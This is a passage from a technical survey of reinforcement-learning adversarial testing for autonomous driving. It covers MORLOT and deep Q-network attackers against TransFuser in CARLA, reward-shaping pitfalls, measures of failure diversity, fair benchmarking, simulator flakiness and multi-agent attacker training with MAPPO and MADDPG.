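Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times per route, for four hours each time. They also found a problem in the original comparison. MORLOT used the simulator's collision sensors, but random testing did not under the default setting of the published code. Random testing counted a collision only if the measured distance between two objects fell to zero. The code measured this distance between their centres, so it missed most real collisions.

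| Average violations in four hours | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random testing did as well as MORLOT on every route. Neither method found violations of more than four of the six requirements in any run.

MORLOT had hardly learned anything, so it had not converged on a bad attack. Its tables had one row for each exact combination of 19 numbers, such as positions and speeds, and those combinations almost never recur. If the car ahead was a centimetre further along than in an earlier run, MORLOT treated the situation as new and started from nothing. When Giamattei and colleagues later ran the same Q-learning algorithm with just one requirement, it chose evenly among the 17 actions, as random testing does.

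MORLOT's rule for switching between requirements also wasted time. MORLOT usually violated the easy requirements first, then turned to collisions with fixed objects. The reward for these was high because TransFuser often passed close to signs and traffic lights. MORLOT used the rest of its budget trying to cause such a collision, but TransFuser never hit a fixed object in any run.

The evidence is mixed on whether the mistake was to pursue six requirements at once. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu (2025) compared attackers that combine several objectives into one reward with attackers that keep them separate, and found that the better choice depends on which objectives the tester combines.

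### A better learner finds one trick

Giamattei and colleagues then gave the attacker a single task, to make TransFuser hit the car ahead, and replaced the tables with a deep Q-network. The network can treat similar situations alike, so it does not have to learn each one separately. They again ran each method 20 times for four hours on each route.

The new attacker caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn. It did no better for roughly the first 50 minutes, while most of its actions were still random, but did better after that. On the straight road, it caused its first collision about an hour earlier on average than random testing did. This still amounts to only a few crashes per four-hour run, because random testing had averaged 1.5 collisions with the car ahead on the straight road and 0.45 on the right-turn route in the replication.

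In most of these crashes, the attacker steered the car ahead into an obstacle on the right side of the road, where the car stopped with its tail still in the lane and TransFuser hit it. In other runs, the car ahead braked and stopped partly in the lane, and TransFuser hit it there too.

This is a real fault that developers would want to know about, but the attacker kept finding the same one. Every collision on the right-turn route happened on the long straight stretch before the turn, so developers could learn nothing from them about how TransFuser handles a right turn. A tester who looked only at the number of violations would have judged the test of that route successful.

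The objective explains this well, because the trick earned the full reward for a crash and a crash in the turn would have earned no more. The exploration schedule probably contributed too. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% in the first 48 minutes, and the buffer held only 2,000 steps, so the attacker soon had little experience of anything but the trick. The experiment does not separate these two influences.

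### How a reward for closeness led away from crashes

On the left turn, the deep Q-network caused fewer collisions than random testing. The average distance between the two cars fell during training, so the network had learned to get close without crashing.

The reward was

r = 1/d while there is no collision, and 1,000,000 for a collision

where d is the distance to the tested vehicle in metres. Ul Haq and colleagues had designed it this way, and Giamattei and colleagues kept it unchanged. The 1/d term is there to guide the attacker, and it assumes that getting closer leads to a crash.

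That assumption failed on the left turn, which began soon after the start, with the first obstacle straight ahead. If the car ahead kept going straight, it hit the obstacle and TransFuser hit the car. Random testing often caused this crash because its small steering changes mostly cancelled out. The deep Q-network learned to steer the car ahead back towards the tested vehicle, which raised 1/d at once but took the car away from the obstacle. On the right-turn route, the same behaviour led to crashes because it also sent the car into the obstacles beside the road.

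The bonus of a million for a crash outweighs the reward for closeness only if the crash is near enough in time, because the discount factor was 0.9 and the attacker acted at every simulation step. Staying 4 metres away indefinitely earns 0.25 per step, or a discounted total of 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5. A certain crash is worth about 5,150 if it is 50 steps away, 27 at 100 steps and 0.14 at 150 steps. Beyond about 122 steps, staying 4 metres away is worth more than the crash.

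For crashes nearer than that, the bonus is still much larger than the reward for staying close, but the crashes are hard to find. The attacker receives 1/d at every step, but it learns about the million only after it has crashed. Each action changes the throttle or steering only slightly, so the attacker has to repeat the right ones many times to crash.

On the left turn, random testing earned a higher average reward than the deep Q-network, so the attacker had settled on a worse policy than one available by its own measure. The search failed there, unlike on the other two routes, where the trick the attacker repeated earned the highest reward available.

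### Better guidance than distance

One fix is to reward the change in closeness instead of closeness itself. If Φ is 1/d, the attacker receives γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. In the discounted sum over a run, all the terms cancel except those for the first and last states. The attacker is still rewarded for approaching the tested vehicle, but it cannot accumulate reward by staying close. At the start of the left turn, where the route to a crash led away from the tested vehicle, this reward would still have encouraged the attacker to move in the wrong direction, but it would have given it no lasting reason to stay near.

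*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, by Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, uses a simpler version of the reward for an attacker that drives ahead of the tested vehicle. The attacker earns 1/(1 + d) only while the gap is closing. If it pulls away, it loses points in proportion to the difference in speed, plus a small constant intended to also penalize matching the tested vehicle's speed.

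Giamattei and colleagues suggest rewarding an estimated probability of collision, which depends on the cars' speeds and positions as well as the distance between them. They also suggest using larger actions, such as "change lane", or holding each action for several steps. With either change to the actions, the attacker would make fewer decisions before the crash, so discounting would reduce the crash's value less.

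Another option is to learn the signal from people. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, had people label moments of simulated highway driving as dangerous or safe, and trained a classifier on the labels. They then searched for failures, guided by either the classifier or the distance to the car ahead. Where the classifier was unsure, its reward fell back on the distance. With the classifier, the median share of unsafe moments in a failure rose from 21% to 32% in one of two starting situations. The failures also varied more in how much dangerous driving they contained, but they could all still have had the same cause.

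### When one attacker does vary its attack

The three-manoeuvre example has only one situation. A real policy chooses its action based on what it observes, so the best attack can differ between situations. If cutting in worked only when the tested vehicle was in the next lane, and braking only when it was directly behind, the policy with the highest expected return would use both. Maximising expected return therefore favours one attack per situation, but not necessarily the same attack in every situation.

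The attacker that Doreste and colleagues trained shows this to some extent. They placed it ahead of the tested vehicle on a two-lane highway, with random lanes and speeds. After training, it caused a crash in 95% of runs on average, compared with 39% for an attacker that chose actions at random. The cars started only 0.5 to 2 metres apart, which helps explain why random actions caused so many crashes. In one of the crashes they describe, both cars changed lane at the same time and the tested vehicle hit the attacker. In another, the tested vehicle stayed in its lane and the attacker moved in front of it. The policy therefore caused crashes in at least two ways, but Doreste and colleagues did not count how often each occurred or how many others there were.

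Humeniuk and colleagues provide stronger evidence that starting situations matter. Their attacker trained with both cars at 25 m/s and a gap of 32 to 80 metres. They then replayed its crash-causing action sequences from other starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, while the driving system reacted as usual. With the same total budget, this produced about 50% more groups of similar failures than only training the attacker. Choosing the new starting conditions at random worked nearly as well as searching for them with a genetic algorithm.

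The extra failures came from actions the attacker had already learned, which exposed other weaknesses when the cars started somewhere else. Some of the attacker's apparent narrowness may therefore come from a limited set of starting conditions, which is much easier to fix than the training algorithm. In the TransFuser experiments, each route had a fixed starting point, so the attacker could succeed by repeating the same attack.

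Varied starts only partly solve the problem, though. If one attack works from every start, an attacker that maximises expected return still gains nothing by learning another.

### Learned attackers against a sampling method

If reinforcement learning were especially prone to settling on one kind of crash, its crashes should be less varied than those found by other search methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The attacker drives ahead of several other cars and has to make them crash into each other without being hit itself. The other cars use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and a standard lane-changing rule.

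The learned attacker used soft actor-critic, an algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus. It observed the scene through simulated lidar and controlled its throttle and steering. Its reward depended on success at the end of the run, with smaller amounts for moving forward and for speed, and included no term for closeness that could have misled training. It was compared with the cross-entropy method, which draws settings for a scripted manoeuvre at random, keeps those that came closest to causing a failure, and draws the next settings from a distribution fitted to them.

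Chang and colleagues compared the methods on a single-lane platoon and a multi-lane highway, with four repetitions and 1,000 samples each. They described each crash by features such as which cars collided and how hard the attacker accelerated. They then measured how well the crashes filled the space of these features, using discrepancy, which is high if the crashes are unevenly spread, and dispersion, which is high if they leave large gaps.

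| | Cross-entropy | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon: failures found | 528 | 104 |
| Platoon: discrepancy | 0.111 | 0.094 |
| Platoon: dispersion | 0.954 | 0.903 |
| Platoon: seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Highway: failures found | 118 | 155 |
| Highway: discrepancy | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Highway: dispersion | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| Highway: seconds per simulation | 2.2 | 7.2 |

In the platoon, the learned attacker found a fifth as many failures, but they were slightly better spread, even though a smaller set of crashes normally leaves larger gaps. On the highway, it found about 30% more failures and left slightly smaller gaps, but spread the crashes less evenly. Overall, it scored slightly better on three of the four measures of spread.

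On the highway, the learned attacker found more failures per simulation than the cross-entropy method, so Chang and colleagues call it more sample-efficient, but its simulations took over three times as long. By their figures, the cross-entropy method found a failure there about every 19 seconds, and the learned attacker found one about every 47 seconds. A tester with a fixed amount of computing time would have found more failures with cross-entropy in both scenarios.

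These results are evidence against the idea that learned attackers always find a narrower range of crashes than the alternatives. They are weaker evidence that learned attackers avoid narrowing, because the cross-entropy method also concentrates on whatever has worked so far, and Chang and colleagues warn that sampling methods can get stuck in local optima. Their comparison left out random testing, which has no such tendency and had matched MORLOT. The features describe how a crash unfolded, not which fault caused it, so a well-spread set of crashes could still come from a single fault in the cruise control.

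## Measuring whether a search has narrowed, and comparing two searches fairly

Testers usually track an attacker's training by plotting its average reward and violation rate, but neither curve shows how many kinds of failure the attacker is finding. If each run ends at its first failure, the violation rate is the sum of the rates for the separate failure types. A rate of 60% can mean that three types each occur in 20% of runs, or that one type occurs in 60%. In the earlier example with three manoeuvres, the crash rate rose throughout training, which looks like steady improvement on a plot, even though braking crashes fell from 45% of all crashes to 3%.

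The reward curve can be a poor indicator even of the number of crashes. The left-turn attacker got closer to TransFuser but caused fewer collisions. On the straight road, Giamattei and colleagues found that their attacker caused more crashes than random testing, although the average distance changed in much the same way for both.

Testers therefore need a separate measure of breadth. Several are in use, and all require the tester to decide beforehand which differences between failures matter.

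### Requirements violated at least once

The simplest measure is the share of listed requirements, such as "keep the lane" and "do not hit a pedestrian", that the search has violated at least once. Giamattei and colleagues used it in their replication with six requirements. The measure needs no clustering and applies in the same way to every search method.

However, the categories are so broad that a search that finds ten different ways to make the tested vehicle hit the car ahead gets the same credit as a search that finds one. Requirements can also overlap. Giamattei and colleagues noticed that when TransFuser hit the car ahead, it had usually left its lane too, so a single event could account for two of the six requirements. And a tester rarely knows whether 100% is possible. None of the methods in their study made TransFuser hit a fixed object, perhaps because the searches were weak or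 because TransFuser had no such fault on those routes.

### Number of failure types

A finer measure is the number of distinct types of failure. People can sort failures into types by watching recordings, but with hundreds of crashes, researchers usually use a clustering algorithm. They then have to choose what the algorithm compares and how similar two crashes must be to count as one type.

Humeniuk and colleagues did this in two stages. They first removed near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before the collision. This left about 200 failures for each driving system. They then described each failure as a sequence of events, with one code per simulation step. For example, 6 stands for a cut-in by the attacker, 7 for braking in front of the tested vehicle, 0 for no event and 999 for the collision:

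0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999

The difference between two failures is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. An algorithm that looks for densely connected groups then sorted the 200 failures into about 12 types. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned both stages on sets of about 100 scenarios that they had sorted by hand, so the 12 types partly reflect their judgement of what counts as similar.

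The measured difference between two attacks also depends on how their actions are coded as numbers, and a longer pause can count for more than a different manoeuvre. Replacing the attacker's cut-in with a move out of the lane changes one number, a difference of 1, while waiting three more steps before braking adds three zeros, a difference of 3.

Still, counting types of failure can change whether one search looks better than another. On one of the two driving systems, choosing starting conditions with a genetic algorithm produced 31% more failures than choosing them at random. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of types of failure on either system.

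In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) compared two searches for starting situations, such as arrangements of parked cars, in which a learned driving policy fails. Neither search trained an attacker. One looked only for likely failures, and the other also looked for situations unlike those it had already selected. On a parking task, the first found a median of 14.5 failures of 5 types, while the second found 10 failures of 7 types.

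Here too, the number of failure types depends on the clustering rule. Bartlett and colleagues clustered the vehicle's paths and allowed another cluster only if it improved a standard measure of separation by at least 20%. A lower threshold could have split the same failures into more types.

Which search appears more varied can also depend on whether the tester clusters the tests or their results. On a track-driving task, the search that sought variety scored slightly lower for variety in its starting situations (57 against 62) but much higher for variety in the failures it found (72 against 34). Variety in failures matters more for finding faults, because very different roads can all expose the same steering error.

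### How evenly the failures are spread

Counting types ignores how often each one occurs. Suppose that two searches each find 100 crashes of the same three types:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Types found | Effective types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 94 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Search 2 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 3 | 2.9 |

The searches have the same number of crashes and the same number of types, but search 1 has almost collapsed onto type A. The last column shows this. It comes from the entropy of the shares p_i:

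H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

effective types = exp(H)

For search 1, H = 0.058 + 0.129 + 0.078 = 0.265, so the effective number of crash types is exp(0.265) = 1.3. For search 2, H = 1.081, which gives 2.9. If all three types were equally common, the result would be exactly 3. In the example with three manoeuvres, the effective number falls from 2.0 to 1.2 during training.

For someone who only wants a list of faults, both searches did equally well, since both found all three. The effective number is more useful as a warning of what a search may miss. If search 1 had stopped after 50 crashes, its chance of having seen no type C crash would have been 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. For search 2 the chance is less than one in a million. (Both figures treat the crashes as independent draws.)

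A tester can inflate this measure without finding anything new. Suppose the attacker came from the left in half of the 94 type A crashes and from the right in the other half. If the tester counts these as two types, the effective number for search 1 rises from 1.3 to 2.5. The tester should therefore set the categories before seeing which search they favour.

The number of crash types a search finds tends to grow with the number of crashes. A search with 1,000 crashes will usually contain more rare types than one with 100, even if both behave the same way. It helps to report the number of types both for equal amounts of simulation and for equal numbers of crashes. Random samples from the larger set can equalize the crash counts.

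### Distance between trajectories

A tester can avoid sorting failures into types by measuring how far apart the cars' paths are. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), for example, defines the diversity of a set of driving policies as the average distance between trajectories over all pairs of policies. For each pair, it uses only the situations that both policies completed successfully. A tester comparing attackers would instead have to use the runs that ended in a crash.

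The average distance between the crashes a search has found can fall when it finds a new one. Suppose a search has found two crashes whose trajectories are 20 metres apart on average. It then finds a third crash, 10 metres from each of the others. The average over the three pairs is (20 + 10 + 10)/3, or 13.3 metres, so the search appears to have narrowed.

The average distance between crashes can also be higher for a search that finds fewer types. If 100 crashes are split equally between two types 20 metres apart, the average is about 10 metres. If they are split almost equally among three types, each 10 metres from the others, it is less than 7 metres.

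Other ways of combining the distances behave differently. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022) lists 47 diversity measures for test roads alone, 45 of which pair one of nine distances with one of five aggregation methods. With so many available, researchers can easily find one that favours their method, so they should choose the measure before running the comparison.

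### Clustering attackers by the situations they create

When a tester has trained many attackers, it may be more useful to group the attackers than the individual crashes. Comparing the weights of their neural networks does not work well, because two networks with very different weights can drive in the same way. Chen and colleagues instead ran each of their attackers many times and estimated how often each traffic situation occurred. They compared these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

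JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if two attackers create the same situations equally often, and 1 if they never create the same situation. The clustering algorithm, DP-Means, starts with all the attackers in one cluster. If an attacker's divergence from every cluster's average exceeds a threshold λ, it starts a new cluster; otherwise it joins the nearest one. The algorithm then recalculates the averages and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

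This avoids choosing the number of clusters directly, but the threshold λ largely determines that number. When λ is close to 0, nearly every attacker becomes its own type, and when λ = 1, all attackers belong to one type. Chen and colleagues set λ by rule of thumb.

The result also depends on which variables describe a situation. *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023) compared how cars merge at different locations. For one location, the divergences were mostly below 0.1 for sideways speed and acceleration, but clearly higher for merge duration. A tester might therefore find one type of attacker when clustering by sideways speed but several when clustering by duration.

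The divergence also ignores how far apart two situations are. Suppose the tester sorts the gap between the cars into half-metre bins. If one attacker always keeps 10.4 metres away and another always keeps 10.6, their gaps fall in different bins and the divergence is 1, the same as if the second attacker always kept 50 metres away.

Comparing the attackers' actions instead can understate how much their behavior differs. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) gives an example in which two policies differ only in their first move but then pass through entirely different states. A measure of how often their actions disagree gives just 1/8. Two attackers that choose different lanes at the start and then drive identically would also look similar, although they may expose different faults.

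### Filled cells in an archive

An archive is a grid whose axes are features of the test, and each cell holds the best test found with that combination of features. (Some methods also use the archive to guide the search.) Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, scores the whole archive by adding up the quality of the test in each cell:

J = f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M)

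Here θ_i is the test in cell i, and f is its quality, such as how badly the tested system performs. Empty cells add nothing. Because J mixes breadth and quality, 50 cells with a quality of 0.4 score the same as 20 cells with a quality of 1. Counting the cells that contain a failure is a clearer measure of coverage.

Suppose a grid has two axes, the gap at which an attacker cuts in and the tested vehicle's speed, each divided into ten intervals. If the driving system does not brake for cars entering its lane, that one fault could fill 40 of the 100 cells. A fault that appears only when two cars brake at once might fill no new cell, because the grid has no axis for the number of braking cars.

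Random testing often does badly on this measure. Nikolaidis gives the example of an archive in which one axis is the average distance between objects. If a program places many objects at random, the average is almost always near its expected value, so the cells for very crowded and very spread-out scenes stay empty. This is a disadvantage if those scenes contain faults. Otherwise, random testing may have found as many faults while filling fewer cells.

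None of these measures identifies faults directly. Two crashes share a fault if the same repair prevents both, which a developer can check only by making the repair and replaying the crashes. Until then, a tester can only sort crashes into types that a developer could plausibly repair separately, and watch recordings of each type. Humeniuk and colleagues watched recordings from their clusters for this reason.

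### Comparing one attacker with several

Suppose a team of three attackers finds five failure types and a single attacker finds two. The team may have done better because it learned to cooperate, but it also had three cars instead of one, and it may have had more simulation time or a broader definition of a crash. A fair comparison has to rule out these other explanations.

A fair comparison gives both searches the same total number of simulator steps, including those used in training and in discarded training runs. If ten attackers each train separately for a million steps, a single-attacker method should get ten million. When three attackers train in the same scene, each simulator step should count once, even though all three learn from it, because this is a real advantage of training them together.

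A fair comparison of two searches requires a clear unit for their budgets. Humeniuk and colleagues gave every method a budget of 4,000 and counted the 3,000 used to train their own method as part of its budget. However, they call the unit "steps" in one place and "evaluations" in another. If an evaluation is a whole run, the two could differ by a factor of 40, the maximum number of steps in their runs. Hours are a poor substitute because they depend on the hardware. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of scenarios they could run in a fixed time grew almost in proportion to the number of parallel simulators.

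Both methods need the same failure detector, because a difference in settings alone had made MORLOT look better than random testing. They also need the same rule for excluding unfair crashes. Three cars can box in the tested vehicle, so without this rule a team could be credited with many crashes that no driver could have avoided.

Two searches should be compared using the same driving system, simulator, roads and starting positions. Results from different papers rarely meet this condition. Cheng and colleagues point out that researchers have built their methods on different simulators and scenario definitions, and that two well-known methods depend on LGSVL, a simulator its developer has discontinued. Both methods in a comparison therefore usually have to be rerun on a common platform.

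**Baselines that separate the explanations.** Comparing the team with one attacker in one car does not show where its advantage comes from. The following baselines help to separate the possible sources:

| Baseline | Attacking cars | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3 | How many failures need no learning |
| One controller steering all the cars | 3 | What three cars achieve without separate learners |
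| Independent learners | 3 | What separate learners achieve without a method for coordinating them |
| Restarts of a single attacker | 1 | What repeated attempts achieve |

Chen and colleagues used a single controller for their three cars. If it finds as many types as the team, the benefit came from having more cars. Independent learners each have their own policy and treat the other attackers as part of the traffic. A method for training teams has to beat independent learners to show that its coordination is useful.

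The random baseline should control the same cars and choose from the same actions as the learned attackers. Researchers can add other simple strategies as baselines. *DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) compared its learned tester with a random strategy, a greedy one and an earlier learned method, on four roads and in four kinds of weather.

### Why restarts matter

Training often depends on chance, such as the initial weights of the network and the first few crashes. Suppose a single training run ends with an attacker that finds a rare failure type with probability 0.2. If ten runs are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

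1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.107 = 0.89

If one attacker finds a rare type of failure 20% of the time, an ensemble of ten independent attackers would find it 89% of the time, even if the ensemble did nothing to encourage variety. To show that a new ten-attacker ensemble method helps, researchers therefore have to compare it with ten plain restarts of a single attacker.

With an equal budget, each restart gets only a tenth of the simulation, which may leave it too little time to learn. If this lowers the probability of finding the rare type from 0.2 to 0.05, ten short runs find it 40% of the time, twice as often as one long run. The short runs do worse only if the probability for each falls below about 0.022. Some attacks may well need enough training to push it that low, so it is worth trying several ways of dividing the budget.

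Restarts do not help if every run settles on the same attack, because repeating the search cannot find a type of attack that each run has zero probability of finding. Runs can all settle on the same attack if one kind of crash is much easier to learn than the rest, or if they all begin from the same position on the same road.

### Random seeds and statistical tests

Researchers need to repeat the whole training with several random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, so changing it produces a new training run. A thousand crashes caused by one trained attacker show in detail what that attacker does, but they show very little about what the next training run would produce. For an ensemble of ten attackers, one repetition means training all ten again.

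Counts of failure types can vary a lot between repetitions. Bartlett and colleagues repeated each search 50 times on the track-driving task. The search that sought variety found a median of 5.5 types, compared with 3 for the other, but the middle half of its results spanned a range of six types. A researcher who ran each search once could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. Giamattei and colleagues used 20 repetitions, and Humeniuk and colleagues used at least 10.

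Most of these studies use rank-based tests, which do not assume that the results are normally distributed. The Mann-Whitney test (also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test) compares two methods by ranking all their results together and checking whether one method's results tend to rank higher. With three runs per method, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, however large the difference. With four, it can fall below 0.05 only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. For three or more methods, Giamattei and colleagues used the Friedman test to check for any difference and the Dunn test to find which pairs differed.

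Researchers report an effect size along with the p-value, because a small p-value does not show that a difference is large. One such measure, the Vargha-Delaney statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to do better.

Researchers also need to choose the outcome measure in advance. On the straight road, Giamattei and colleagues found that the deep Q-network's lead over random testing was significant for total crashes, but not for how quickly crashes accumulated, measured by the area under the curve. With 47 diversity measures to choose from, a significant difference is more likely to appear by chance. If the measures were independent and two methods were equally good, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 91%. Many of the measures are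 probably correlated, which lowers the figure, but anyone who tries them all is still likely to find a significant difference.

### When the same test gives different results

Driving simulators often give different results even when a test is repeated with the same seed. A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing in it has changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the causes of this variation.

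In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each, with a later version of TransFuser driving. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of violations differed between runs. Collisions with other vehicles were among the violations that varied most, which makes crash counts less reliable. The differences usually began as the simulator set up the scene. In 217 scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three observations. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving system, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

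One CARLA scenario, in which another car cuts in on a motorway, had six different outcomes in ten runs of the same test. In one run, the other car got ahead before cutting in and caused a severe collision. In another, it was still behind and the collision was milder. A clustering algorithm could count these as different failure types. To see how much of the measured variety is noise, a tester can replay one attack ten times and apply the diversity measure to the results.

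Flakiness also distorts failure counts. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) examined five combinations of simulator and driving system and found that between 1% and 74% of tests switched between passing and failing. Random testing found between 12 and 888 more failures when it ran each test several times and kept the worst result than when it ran each test once.

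Much of that difference can arise without a better search. If a scenario ends in a crash 10% of the time, the chance of at least one crash in ten runs is 65%. A method that reruns its tests will therefore report more failures than one that does not, so methods being compared should use the same number of reruns and the same rule for combining the results. Amini and colleagues conclude that the number of failures may be unreliable for comparing testing methods.

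Discarding flaky tests can throw away real faults, but *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that researchers have proposed few other remedies. In one scenario that Amini and colleagues describe, the tested vehicle hit a cyclist in one run and avoided them in another, and both runs looked realistic. Developers would want to know about that crash even if it happened in only three runs out of ten. In a different scenario, the car drove normally in one run but veered off the road for no apparent reason in another and hit a building. A tester should report how often each failure recurs and inspect the strange ones, instead of treating both kinds the same way.

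Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking the simulator before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. Ideally, testers would also rerun every test in the main experiment, but this can be very slow. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average. At that rate, rerunning 200 crashes ten times each would take 433 hours on one simulator, while rerunning one crash from each of 12 types would take 26. Rerunning only one crash per type is risky, because the chosen crash may be one that rarely recurs, and the tester could then dismiss the whole type. Rerunning three per type would take 78 hours and make that mistake less likely.

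## Training several attackers to cooperate in one scene

The tested vehicle can often avoid a hazard in more than one way. When the car ahead brakes, for example, the tested vehicle can brake too or change lanes. A single attacker can usually block only one of these options. Two attackers can block both, and so expose faults that wouldn't appear if the vehicle could change lanes.

Suppose the tested vehicle follows another car at 25 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and can brake as hard as the car ahead. It needs a gap of at least 5 metres to avoid hitting that car in an emergency stop. A driving system that keeps only 3 metres has a fault, but it may avoid a crash every time by swerving into the next lane. If it does, a single attacker braking in front of it will not expose the fault. With a second attacker blocking that lane, the same braking causes a crash. This is a responsible failure,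 because the driving system chose the short gap.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they tested STARS, their 2021 method. In one case, the tested vehicle was following another car in the outermost lane while two attackers drove in the lane beside it. The tested vehicle failed to slow down and hit the car ahead. At a merge, the attackers coordinated their timing. One kept its distance ahead of the tested vehicle on the main road, while another adjusted its speed on the ramp and joined at the right moment. The tested vehicle changed lanes in response and hit a car slightly behind it in the next lane.

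Several attackers can also box in the tested vehicle completely, so the check for responsibility matters at least as much for a team as for a single attacker.

### Why attackers in one scene need a common critic

Attackers that learn independently have trouble finding plans that require cooperation. Suppose that braking causes a crash in 80% of runs when a partner closes the next lane, and in 10% when the lane is open. An attacker that ignores its partner learns only the average, which is 45% if the partner closes the lane half the time. If the partner later learns to close it nine times out of ten, the average rises to 73%. The attacker's old estimate is then wrong, although its own behaviour has not changed.

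A single controller for all the attacking cars avoids this problem but has far more actions to choose from. Three attackers with five actions each have 5³ = 125 possible combinations at every step.

Most team methods use a compromise called *centralised training with decentralised execution*:

1. At each step, every attacker chooses an action from its own observations.
2. The simulator applies all the actions, along with the driving system's response, and returns the next state and the rewards.
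3. A *critic*, a network that estimates the return, learns from information about the whole scene. In some methods this includes every attacker's action.
4. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to adjust the attackers' policies.
5. After training, the tester discards the critic, and each attacker drives on its own observations.

In the braking example, a critic that is given whether the lane is closed can learn the 80% and the 10% separately, and both estimates stay correct when the partner's behavior changes. But the partner may still not learn to close the lane, and the team can still settle on a poor joint plan.

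### MAPPO: one policy for all attackers

STARS trains its attackers with multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO). All the attackers share one policy network and one value network (the critic). For each attacker, the policy takes in the presence, position and velocity of the five nearest vehicles and returns probabilities for five actions: accelerate, slow down, change lane left, change lane right, or do nothing. The attackers behave differently because they are in different places. Sharing the networks speeds up learning, since a step with three attackers supplies three training examples.

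After a batch of runs, the algorithm calculates an *advantage* A for each action, which is roughly how much better things went than the value network had predicted. It then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) + σS

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. S measures the policy's randomness, and σ sets its weight.

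Suppose an attacker braked with probability 0.20, the advantage was 3, and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.24 makes ρ equal to 1.2, and the first term is 3.6. Raising it to 0.30 would give 4.5 without the limit, but with the limit it still gives 3.6. Going beyond 0.24 therefore doesn't increase the objective in this update. Small steps are useful in a team because changing one attacker alters the conditions under which the others learned.

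Liu and colleagues describe the value network's input only as each attacker's "local state", so it is unclear how much of the scene that input covers. Their reward also does little to separate the attackers' contributions. The Hazard Arbitration Reward gives every attacker 10 points for a crash, including an attacker that was far away and had no influence on it. Only the penalty for aggressive driving depends on what the individual attacker did.

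### MADDPG: a critic for each attacker

Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which dates from 2017, gives each attacker i its own policy μᵢ and its own critic Qᵢ. The policy outputs one definite action, such as braking at 3 m/s², and training adds random noise so that the attacker tries alternatives. The critic takes in the state of the scene, x, and the actions of all N attackers:

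Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)

Training draws past steps from a replay buffer and uses them twice. It first moves the critic's estimate towards the target

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

where rᵢ is the attacker's reward, x′ is the next state and a₁′, …, a_N′ are the actions the attackers' policies would choose there. (Qᵢ′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady, and the policies that choose these actions are slow copies too.) It then adjusts the attacker's policy in the direction

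∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)

The second factor measures how the estimated return would change if attacker i changed its action slightly while the others kept theirs. Suppose a partner is already beside the tested vehicle, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.56 when the attacker brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead of 3. The attacker should brake a little harder in this situation. The first factor converts this adjustment into changes to the policy network, whose only input is the attacker's own observation oᵢ.

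MADDPG can reuse old experience, while MAPPO has to collect new runs after each update. MADDPG also allows each attacker a different reward, so it works for competing attackers too. But it needs a separate policy and critic for each attacker, and every critic's input grows with the number of attackers. A policy shared by all the attackers, as in STARS, can control two or ten of them without changing the network.

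### Attackers with their own driving goals

In 2019, Wachi used MADDPG to train attackers against a simple rule-based driver. The critics also received the driver's observations and actions, which is reasonable when developers are testing their own system. Each attacker's reward had two parts:

rᵢ = personal reward + α · adversarial reward

In the driving experiment, attackers earned a personal reward for staying near the centre of the road and arriving quickly, so an attacker that rammed the tested vehicle lost some of that reward. The adversarial reward depended on the tested vehicle failing, and Wachi used three techniques to make this reward easier to learn from.

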